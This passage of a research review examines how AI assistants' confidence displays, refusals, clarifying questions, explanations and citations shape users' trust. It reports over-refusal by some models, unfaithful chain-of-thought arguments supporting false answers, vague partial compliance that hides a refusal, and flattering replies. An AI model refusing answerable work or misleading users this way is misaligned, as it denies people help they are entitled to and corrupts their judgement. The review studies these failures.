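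Among participants who saw a confidence display, high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of the reply from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Whether the reply was actually right made almost exactly the same difference, so people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The format of the display had little effect on trust, which was highest with the small labels and lowest with the percentages, a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations.

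Once the participants learned whether the reply was right, the differences between displays disappeared, as one would expect, since a forecast adds nothing after the result is known. This suggests that a display of confidence will not protect a chatbot's reputation after an error or damage it after a success. A more basic limit is that the researchers paired high and low confidence with right and wrong replies regardless of whether they matched. The displays therefore contained no information on average, so the experiment shows how far they shift opinion but not whether accurate displays help users tell right replies from wrong ones.

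Fregosi and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an AI's stated confidence matches the correctness of its advice. Using the judge-advisor procedure, they gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each, along with advice from a simulated AI labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The advice was right on 10 of the puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. On seven, confidence was low for right advice and high for wrong advice. The label was moderate on the remaining five.

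Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the confidence label matched whether the advice was right, and by only 2 points where it misled. Misleading labels led participants both to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Participants were more likely to give up a right answer when wrong advice was labelled as confident. Those who started with a wrong answer usually took right advice if it was labelled highly confident, but usually kept their own answer if it was labelled only slightly confident.

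These figures compare good labels with bad ones, and nobody saw the advice without a label. The good labels were also better than any real ones could be, because the AI was highly confident whenever it was right and doubtful whenever it was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues call these labels well calibrated, but they also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers.

An earlier experiment included the missing comparison and found no benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students saw a recommendation that was right 75% of the time. About half also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned in training that these meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, but average discrimination (d′) was 1.98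 with them and 1.99 without.

The students noticed the labels. When the system was only somewhat confident, they took longer over their decisions and rejected more of the wrong recommendations (74%, against 64% when it was highly confident). But they also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones (87% against 91%). Their willingness to agree changed with the label from one mission to the next, and these changes roughly cancelled out over the whole task.

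A simple calculation goes some way towards reconciling the two experiments. Suppose a user can't judge the advice itself, so she either follows it or relies on her own answer. Let u be her accuracy alone, h the accuracy of confident advice and l the accuracy of hedged advice. She should follow whichever source is more accurate, so the label changes what she should do only if

l < u < h

In the vehicle task, the students got about 83% right in training without help. Confident advice was right 90% of the time and hedged advice 60%, so the condition holds, but the possible gain is small. The two labels were equally common, so a student who followed all the confident advice and otherwise worked alone would have got about 86.5% right. Based on the rates that Tatasciore and colleagues report, students without labels already got about 84% right, so following this rule perfectly would have added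 two or three points.

The logic puzzles left far more room for improvement, since people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of them alone. On the puzzles with fitting labels, h was 100% and l was 0%, so someone who knew nothing about logic could have used the label to decide. The choice of comparison also widened the contrast. If Tatasciore and colleagues had added a group with misleading labels, they would probably have found a large difference between good and bad labels too.

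Tatasciore and colleagues give a similar reason for the better results in McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study, in which pilots used an aid for detecting ice on the aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence, but only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Because this difference was so large, the pilots could do well by always rejecting low-confidence advice, and some reported doing so, although this meant rejecting correct advice in a quarter of those cases. Tatasciore and colleagues also suggest that labels may be more useful to people who are too busy to check the advice themselves, because graded warnings had helped in experiments where participants had a second task.

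### Marking the doubtful part of an answer

A single confidence level doesn't suit a long reply, which may contain nine sound statements and one dangerous one. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore tested uncertainty displays with different levels of detail. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions using replies from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the replies. The second also saw one uncertainty score per reply, the third a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth red shading on individual words, darker where uncertainty was higher. All participants could open links and search the web.

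Shading increased how often people agreed with the model from 67.4% to 73.0% of cases. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the reply was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. These increases are nearly equal, so the shading made participants more accepting without making them noticeably better at finding errors. Their accuracy was 64.8% with shading and 65.7% without any display.

It seems odd that marks of doubt would increase agreement, especially since Bo's highlighted words had made people follow less advice of both kinds. Readers may assume that the unshaded words have been checked. The shading was also based on the probability the model gave each word, when readers needed to know how likely the statement was to be true. A word's probability can be low just because several phrasings would work, and every word in a fluent false statement can have a high probability.

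The diagram of reasoning steps did not raise agreement, but participants who saw it checked other sources less often. They opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess the reply without going elsewhere. If so, it was no better than the checks it replaced, because accuracy did not improve. The single score didn't improve accuracy either.

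The weak results may come from the uncertainty estimates themselves. The researchers deliberately did not select replies with good estimates, because they wanted to test what current methods produce. Those methods are often overconfident about wrong answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the displays a company could easily add now than about what detailed marking could achieve with better estimates.

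For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people read long replies and found that they struggled to decide which parts to question. The U-Lens tool therefore uses the estimates to list specific doubtful points in order of priority, show what might be wrong with each and suggest how to check it. In a test, 18 people, mostly students in their early twenties, each checked one reply with U-Lens and another with a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. They could check only five points in each reply.

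Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on correct statements when they had the sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes rather than 29. One participant explained what the plain labels lacked: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?"

Participants' final judgements about the points they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. The task also required people to check, so it can't show whether they would check at home. The list can also lead to a version of the omission error. Six participants worried that it broke up their reading or drew their attention away from unmarked text, and one admitted to not reading that text very carefully.

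### When uncertainty improves discrimination

A hedge can improve a user's decisions when it marks answers that are much less reliable than the rest and the user has a better alternative to following them. Suppose a chatbot's answers about drug interactions are right 95% of the time when it doesn't hedge and 70% of the time when it does. If the user's only alternative is a guess that is right half the time, the hedged answer is still the better bet. If the hedge leads her to guess instead, she will reject some wrong answers but even more right ones, and end up worse off.

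The same hedge becomes useful when she can phone a pharmacist. She can't call about every question, but she can use the hedge to choose the calls most likely to catch an error. One of Warren's interviewees described using confidence this way, to judge "how much research I should put in myself". Given the stakes, she needs 95% confidence before taking the tablet, so an answer at 70% is a reason to wait even when the pharmacy is shut.

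Hedging that doesn't reliably track whether the advice is correct makes users less likely to accept the advice without helping them tell right from wrong. Examples are a disclaimer under every reply and a model whose default wording scores near 0.5. Hedging can have the same effect even when it does track correctness. In the vehicle task, accurate labels made students more suspicious of both right and wrong recommendations, and the students already knew enough to catch most errors themselves.

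There is some disagreement about whether a model that can't be well calibrated should err towards confidence or caution. Warren and colleagues favour caution because trust fell most when a wrong reply had come with high confidence. One interviewee said that such an error would probably end his use of AI. The fall may have been larger partly because high confidence had raised people's opinion of the reply to begin with. But in the logic puzzles, participants usually rejected correct advice when the AI sounded unsure of it, which could be the worse mistake in an emergency.

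## What refusals and clarifying questions do to trust

A model that is unsure of an answer can withhold it instead of hedging. If the chatbot tells the woman with the headache that it doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, she has no wrong answer to follow. The refusal may also help her judge how far to trust its other answers, depending on why it declined.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, distinguishes between unanswerable questions, gaps in the model's knowledge, and conflicts with human values such as safety or privacy. The survey uses "abstention" for all of these. A narrower definition is more useful for judging accuracy. Under this definition, a model abstains when it declines because it lacks the knowledge or confidence to answer. In a policy refusal, it declines because the request breaks a rule.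 A model that won't explain how to pick a lock may be able to explain it correctly, so the refusal doesn't indicate how accurate the model is. *Cannot or Should Not?* makes a similar distinction and criticizes existing classifications for often covering only rule-based refusals.

### Why abstention should raise trust in the other answers

Suppose a model would get 80 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. It abstains on 20, of which it would have got 15 wrong and 5 right. It gets 75 of the remaining 80 right, or about 94%. The user sees 5 wrong answers instead of 20, so she has good reason to trust each answer more than if the model never abstained.

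More generally, let p be the share of all questions the model would get right, s the share on which it abstains, and q the share of those that it would have got right. Then

accuracy of the remaining answers = (p − sq) / (1 − s)

A model's accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than its accuracy on all questions only if it would have done worse on the ones it declines. If a model that is right 80% of the time declined 20 questions at random, it would withhold about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and its remaining answers would still be about 80% right. Policy refusals also leave accuracy unchanged when the rule has nothing to do with how well the model knows the subject.

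The user still has to do something about the 20 unanswered questions. If the model had answered them and she had followed its answers, she would have got 5 right, so she gains if her alternative does better. A coin toss would do better if the questions were all yes-or-no. But even the improved accuracy of 94% may be too low for a dangerous decision. The woman with the headache wants to be 95% sure before she takes the tablet.

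Wen and colleagues list several scores for abstention, which are best read together. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, here 80%. Reliable accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, here 94%, but a model could score 100% by answering only one easy question. Effective reliability is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of all questions, so abstentions count as zero. Here it rises from 0.60 without abstention to 0.70 with it.

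### How often models decline

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request or a question the model could have answered. In the example, the model withholds 5 (about 6%) of the 80 answers it would have got right.

Real models can refuse far too often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false statements when it answered, but declined 57% of the answerable questions. In another test cited there, Qwen2-VL fully refused 23% of harmless requests. Both models are old, and rates vary widely between model families, so these figures show how large over-refusal can get, but not how common it is in the assistants people use today. Models also abstain too little, and even leading ones had difficulty declining when they should on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions published in 2026.

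Training meant to prevent false answers can cause over-refusal. Developers can replace a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and train it on the result. According to the research that Wen and colleagues review, this improves abstention but can also make the model decline questions it could have answered. Further training can reduce the problem by using pairs of responses in which the preferred one answers questions the model can answer and declines those it can't.

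*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured policy refusals by sending 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models declined 77% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time when the request was for specialised advice. Individual models complied with between 8% and 38% of the requests. A safety classifier had labelled every request unsafe, so these figures don't measure over-refusal.

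### How users react when a model declines

Nahar and colleagues tested whether people value an AI's refusals as much as the arithmetic implies they should. In February 2026 they recruited 599 US adults, most of whom used AI tools at least a few times a week. Each participant saw 18 general questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, and clicked to reveal a response. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question in advance. Every refusal was the same short statement that the AI was unable to answer.

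The researchers divided participants into five groups. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In each pair, one group was also given a reason for the refusal, which was that the AI had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. The other responses were half true and half false. Participants rated their satisfaction with every response and the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5.

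| Refusals among 18 responses | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Accuracy: true answers | Accuracy: false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 |
| Two, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 |
| Four, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 |

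In every group that saw refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They rated the accuracy of false answers close to the middle of the scale, so a typical participant probably thought a false answer might well be right. The result therefore doesn't show that people knowingly preferred falsehoods. When asked at the end whether they would rather get some answer than none, participants also averaged near the middle of the scale.

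When two of the 18 responses were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with those refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four were refusals, the increase was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Reasons didn't fully make up for the refusals. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group with none, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

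The last two columns show the most important result for calibration. People who saw refusals did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate than people who saw none did. They took a refusal as a sign that the AI was unsure about that particular question, putting its confidence at around 30%, but they did not infer that it was surer of the questions it answered.

Participants were right not to trust the other answers more when the assistant refused some questions. Half of the answers were false in every group, and the researchers had rotated the refusals across questions. As in the random case from the arithmetic, refusing did not make the remaining answers more reliable. Participants had no way of knowing this, so the result suggests that people don't spontaneously treat a refusal as evidence of higher standards. But it doesn't show whether they would trust an assistant more if its abstentions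 removed most of its errors. Each participant also used only one system, and without a comparison, people may find it hard to notice that an assistant is selective.

Nahar and colleagues also measured the need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. People with a strong need for closure rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher overall than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 among people with a weak need for closure. So if a company removed refusals to please these users, it would give more false answers to people who are less able to spot them.

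### What happens if models learn from these preferences

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, rewarding the model for the kind of response that people prefer. Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess. Their numbers make the point more strongly than they do themselves. Take the group with two explained refusals, where people disliked refusals least. If an answer has a probability r of being right, its expected satisfaction rating is

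3.77r + 2.99(1 − r)

A refusal gets a rating of 1.91. The answer gets a higher rating even when r is 0, so a model trained only on these ratings would never refuse, even if it were sure its answer was wrong.

Abstaining can improve a model's score only if wrong answers score lower than refusals. Effective reliability gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so a model trained on it should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A test that counts only right answers gives 0 for both errors and abstentions, so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues, whom Nahar's team cites, argue that such tests encourage hallucination.

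Developers don't have to train on satisfaction alone, and Wen and colleagues describe several alternatives. Kang and colleagues, for example, designed a reward that ranks abstaining above answering incorrectly. Such a reward is easiest to use for factual questions, where the developer can check the answers. For a long reply about a user's pension or marriage, the developer may have little evidence of quality except which replies people liked.

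One good objection to drawing conclusions about trust from these ratings is that the typical session lasted less than 17 minutes, nobody acted on an answer, and nobody found out which answers were false until the end. Someone who had followed a false answer and been harmed by it might be much happier with a refusal the next time. The participants' overall ratings of the systems, which covered trust, competence and usefulness, give the objection some support, because they did not differ detectably between the five groups. People can evidently dislike a refusal without thinking less of the assistant. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) makes a related case about mental health support, treating refusals as part of a continuing interaction instead of as isolated events.

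But longer use would not necessarily favour refusals. Users notice every refusal at once but may never discover that an answer was false. Over several months, they could therefore notice many failures by a cautious assistant and very few by one that guessed. To find out which effect is stronger, a study would need to follow people for longer and let them discover at least some of the errors.

### The wording of a refusal

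*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) studied denials caused by technical limits or policy. People found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) focused on policy refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 people requests on subjects such as privacy or offensive language and asked them to imagine an innocent or a malicious motive for each. The response was a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, partial compliance or full compliance. Participants liked full compliance best, even when the imagined motive was malicious. Partial compliance came second and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

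However, partial compliance is a poor model for abstention. Zheng and colleagues define it as a response that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and doesn't say that the model is refusing. People like this wording best, but it hides the refusal, which they need to know about to judge the answer. Partial compliance may be sensible when a user wants to cause harm. But if the woman asks about ibuprofen and warfarin and gets a few pleasant paragraphs about painkillers in general, she may assume that the chatbot would have mentioned any danger, which is how omission errors arise.

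Li and colleagues classified the reasons that models give for declining. Of the refusals of harmful requests, 70% appealed to ethics, 6% to the model's own rules and 1% to a lack of ability, while 23% gave no reason. Refusals without a reason came mostly from older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 appealed to ethics in 92% of its own. Newer models therefore make it easier to recognise a policy refusal. (A stated reason is not necessarily the real one, since the model generates it in the same way as any other text.)

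OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also became less apologetic, apologising in more than 90% of refusals early in 2024 but in 4% or fewer by early 2026. About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm presented the request as morally wrong, which Li and colleagues fear could deepen a distressed user's shame. They analysed only the models' responses, not how people reacted to them. In 55% of refusals the model offered to help with something else, and in 39% it provided an alternative.

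To help users calibrate their trust, a refusal needs to make clear whether the model lacks the answer or is withholding it. If a user asks about a drug combination, "I couldn't find reliable information about this combination" gives her a reason to ring the pharmacist, and perhaps to trust the chatbot a little more when it does answer, whereas "I can't help with that" gives her no reason to do either.

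### Asking questions before answering

When a question is ambiguous or incomplete, the assistant can ask for the missing information instead of declining. If the chatbot asked the woman which other medicines she takes, she would mention the warfarin.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested how clarifying questions affect the way people read the answer. The study gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. A written brief set out firm requirements, for instance that someone must install the lock within a week. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, and followed their choices in its answer. For the other half, it answered immediately and picked the preferences at random. Each participant received one answer that met all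 the requirements and two that each broke one.

Participants who had answered the assistant's clarifying questions accepted more of its answers without changes. The share rose from 61% to 76% for correct answers and from 39% to 52% for faulty ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) barely changed, from 0.56 to 0.66, while the response criterion moved from 0 to −0.38. The questions made people more willing to accept an answer but not much better at telling whether it was sound. Participants also spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer instead of 81, and felt less need to double-check.

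Trust ratings did not differ detectably between the two groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in reliance. Participants who had answered questions felt better understood, however, which may explain why they were most lenient on the points the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a fault in one of those areas and 43% of answers with a fault elsewhere. In the first case, for example, the lock would suit their wish to install it themselves but arrive a week too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange made the matter feel settled, or that an answer looks carefully considered when it fits the user's stated preference.

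Greater acceptance was partly justified, because people who had not answered questions often got answers that ignored their tastes. They asked for changes to suit their preferences in 19% of cases, compared with 11% among people who had answered questions. As with hedging, whether the benefit outweighs the harm also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 90 of 100 answers were sound and people accepted sound and faulty answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the questions would lead them to accept about 13 more sound answers and one more faulty one.

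The assistant in the experiment asked only about preferences, never about facts that determine whether the advice is safe, so the experiment also left out the main benefit of a medical question. The corresponding risk for the woman is that the chatbot asks about stomach ulcers, is told she has none, and approves the ibuprofen without asking about other medicines. She might feel that the chatbot had checked everything, because it sounded like a doctor and asked a sensible question. She would also have less chance of catching this error than the participants, who could compare the answer with a written list of requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an answer that broke a requirement, but only one found an answer that misstated a source.

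### Giving no advice at all

An assistant can avoid giving wrong advice by giving none. *Trust by Design* (2026) describes CASELy, a chatbot that Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel built to help students reflect on stressful situations at university. It asks one open question at a time, based on what the student has written, and they instructed it not to recommend or interpret anything. They argue that this calibrates trust by limiting the chatbot's authority, so that students treat it as an aid to reflection rather than an expert.

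The evidence so far is very slight. Four students tried the system for about 15 minutes, three with the dialogue and one without. The three rated it 1.50 on average on a user experience scale where 0 is neutral, and the fourth rated it 0. The comparison group was therefore one person, and the scale measures whether a product is pleasant and practical to use, not whether people trust it the right amount. One participant said that the bot "tells you that you think correctly" whether you do or not. Hassan and colleagues present this as evidence of honest, unflattering responses, though it sounds more like flattery. The system also gave some advice before the dialogue, listing areas for improvement and suggesting exercises.

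Calibration would be hard to measure here even in a large trial, because CASELy makes no recommendations that could prove right or wrong. Its approach suits questions with no correct answer, such as how a student feels about a quarrel with a classmate, where the aim is to help people think. It would do little for the woman with the headache, who can't work out by reflection that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. An assistant that only asked what she thought would avoid giving her bad advice, but it would also fail to warn her about the interaction.

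## Explanations, sources and whether users check

Assistants that give advice usually explain it, and often link to web pages. Either could help a user who can't judge the answer directly. If the chatbot tells the woman with the headache that she can take the ibuprofen, she can look for a flaw in its reasoning or open the cited page.

### How a wrong answer gets a good reason

A language model can often make a convincing case for a false claim. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, with a coherent argument each time, so at least one of the arguments supported a false answer.

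How much a reader can learn from a convincing reason depends on how often wrong answers come with one too:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing reason / share of wrong answers with a convincing reason)

Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If it gives convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, a convincing reason raises the odds that an answer is right to only about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. The reader may feel much surer, even though the answer is barely more likely to be right. If only 30% of the wrong answers came with convincing reasons, the odds would rise to 12 to 1, or 92%.

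Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. The working for a sum lets a reader check the answer by redoing each step, but an account of how warfarin acts in the liver lets a reader check only if they already know some pharmacology. They add that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

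### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim, who also led the experiment on first-person hedges, tested explanations and sources together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants saw one prepared response to each question from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half of the time. The response came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct.

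The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's, and how many of their answers were right as a result. The last column applies the same rates to an assistant that is right 90% of the time.

| Response included | Matched Theta when right | Matched Theta when wrong | Own answers right (Theta right 50%) | Own answers right (if Theta were right 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
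| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow more answers, both right and wrong. Sources helped people tell the two apart, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Even without explanations or sources, people followed more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

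The best version depends on how accurate the assistant is. Sources alone gave the best results in the experiment, but once an assistant is right more than about 57% of the time, adding an explanation helps more than it harms, because it leads people to accept right answers they would otherwise have rejected. Anything else that raised trust would have the same benefit. However, the explanation also makes the rare wrong answer harder to catch. Adding one to a bare wrong answer raised people's confidence in their own answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

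Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions may not explain the difference, because the researchers didn't plant them and these three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the study didn't test whether a slip in a sound explanation would make people reject a right answer.

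In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in some model-written arguments about whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. They showed one argument to each of 800 people. Participants reported an error in 69% of the arguments that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those that left out a crucial step, compared with 16% of the sound arguments. Omissions barely lowered trust, from 3.23 to 2.86 out of 7. They were also the most common flaw in the unedited arguments the researchers examined from six models.

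An explanation that misled the woman with the headache could easily be of this kind, containing only true statements about ibuprofen but omitting bleeding.

### Whether people open the sources

Although sources helped, 189 of Kim's 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time and followed the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had sources but didn't open them answered correctly 24% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so clicking may not account for the whole difference.

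Clicking is also uncommon on real chatbots. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over references or clicked on them less than 25% of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction stayed high even on systems whose references were less accurate.

Kim's team supplied real and relevant sources, but a chatbot's citation may not support its answer. In a small workshop study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. They varied whether the answer began with "I'm not sure" and whether its citation led to a page that supported it or to an unrelated one. Participants opened the citation for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of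 the others. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

Encouragingly, a hedge can prompt people to look at a citation. But the researchers balanced right and wrong answers across the conditions, so an unrelated citation didn't indicate a wrong answer, and they don't report how many right answers people rejected because of one. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. They imply that people who didn't open the citation adopted nearly every answer whose citation was unrelated but only about 62% of those whose citation matched, though they couldn't have known which was which. Because the study had only six participants, it is more useful as a design for a larger experiment than as evidence.

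### People who always check and people who never do

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot's answer to each, and a button that opened a Google search. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

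Checking was mostly a matter of habit. For every one of the six questions, 82 people visited at least one page other than an AI tool, while 63 never visited one. There was no detectable difference in how often people checked right and wrong chatbot answers. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at outside pages. One participant explained, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

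Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards. Someone who had checked six answers and found three wrong would naturally report less trust, so checking may have changed people's trust, which could explain part of the link between the two. People with more trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out.

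More surprisingly, visiting ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate. One likely reason is that the researchers looked for questions on which websites disagree and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. For example, a participant who was asked which non-primates first recognised themselves in a mirror could find many pages naming Asian elephants, although a study of dolphins came five years earlier. Searching would probably help more with a question about taking warfarin with ibuprofen. People who consulted other AI tools did get more questions right, but the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more tools, so the higher scores may reflect who these people were more than any help from the tools.

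The chatbot had linked to only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited, so a company that counted clicks on its own links would have missed nearly all of the checking. However, most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed may check more than average.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, taken from real conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model classified these replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"), and 28.7% were checks or challenges.

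As in Yazan's experiment, this scrutiny was very uneven. Among conversations with at least five such replies, the most sceptical tenth had scrutiny rates of about 71% or more. Sceptical conversations were most common when people wanted technical help and much less common when they wanted help with writing. Users were only slightly more likely to ask for support or object after an answer that expressed uncertainty.

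The recorded answers also gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The records probably omit some sources that users saw on screen. Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, attached 5 to 10 sources to each answer Kim's team collected, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the conversation records contain a web address.

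These rates are a poor guide to how often people verify advice, because they count a user who phones a pharmacist and then carries on chatting as accepting the advice, but one who types "Are you sure?" as checking it. Such questions may achieve little. In interviews that Kim's team held before the main experiment, 16 people answered three questions each with ChatGPT's help, then went back and questioned it further. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8.

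### When checking is worth the trouble

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) borrows an account of effort from behavioural economics. People weigh the time and thought that a check would take against what they stand to gain from a better answer. In a simple form, checking is worthwhile when

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check would reveal it × cost of following a wrong answer > cost of checking

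Suppose the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a check catches 90% of its errors. If a bad recipe wastes an hour, it is worth spending up to about 2.7 minutes to check one. If the woman would give up 100 hours to avoid a bleed, it is worth spending up to 4.5 hours to check the ibuprofen advice, far longer than a call to a pharmacist would take.

The same account explains why explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance. In many experiments, checking an answer took about as much effort with the explanation as without it, so people had no more reason to try. The account also predicts that people will check more when the evidence is easy to reach, and they seem to. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked people to judge an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and let them click to reveal the evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*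 (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim, and only three opened none. The task may explain part of the contrast with Kim's experiment, since people who are asked to check facts will probably look at the evidence.

Participants used the evidence less when they also had a written explanation. Kim's team suggests putting sources above the explanation, so that people see them before they feel satisfied. Warren and colleagues, whose confidence displays included one with source icons, conclude from earlier research that how an assistant presents its sources affects whether people check them. Liao and Sundar tested a verification tool that was also meant to make checking easier.

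Yazan's participants earned £12.50 an hour plus 10p for each right answer. Even if they had known that the chatbot was wrong half the time, a perfect check would have earned them only 5p on average, or about 14 seconds' pay. The 82 people who checked every question must have had reasons other than money, such as curiosity, pride or a belief that the researchers expected it.

A bigger difficulty is that users must guess how likely an answer is to be wrong, which would explain why Yazan's participants checked right and wrong answers equally often. A cue from the assistant may help. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a single uncertainty score for each reply checked less when the reply was right than when it was wrong, though their final answers were no more accurate.

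Checking answers can help users even when they can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and a user who normally follows every answer checks 30 at random against a reliable source. She can expect to catch 6 of the 20 errors and still follow all 80 right answers, whereas warnings on 30 random answers would lead her to reject some right ones too.

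### Advice with no right answer

Users can't settle some questions by checking a source, such as whether a parent should take a promotion that means less time with the children. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examined how people choose an advisor for such questions. Its 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values, then read replies from three AI advisors to each of eight dilemmas and chose which advisor they would want to ask.

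One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who scores higher on caring for others than on achievement, one advisor recommended the party because being there shows care. A second also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. A third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend over the years also means not overextending yourself.

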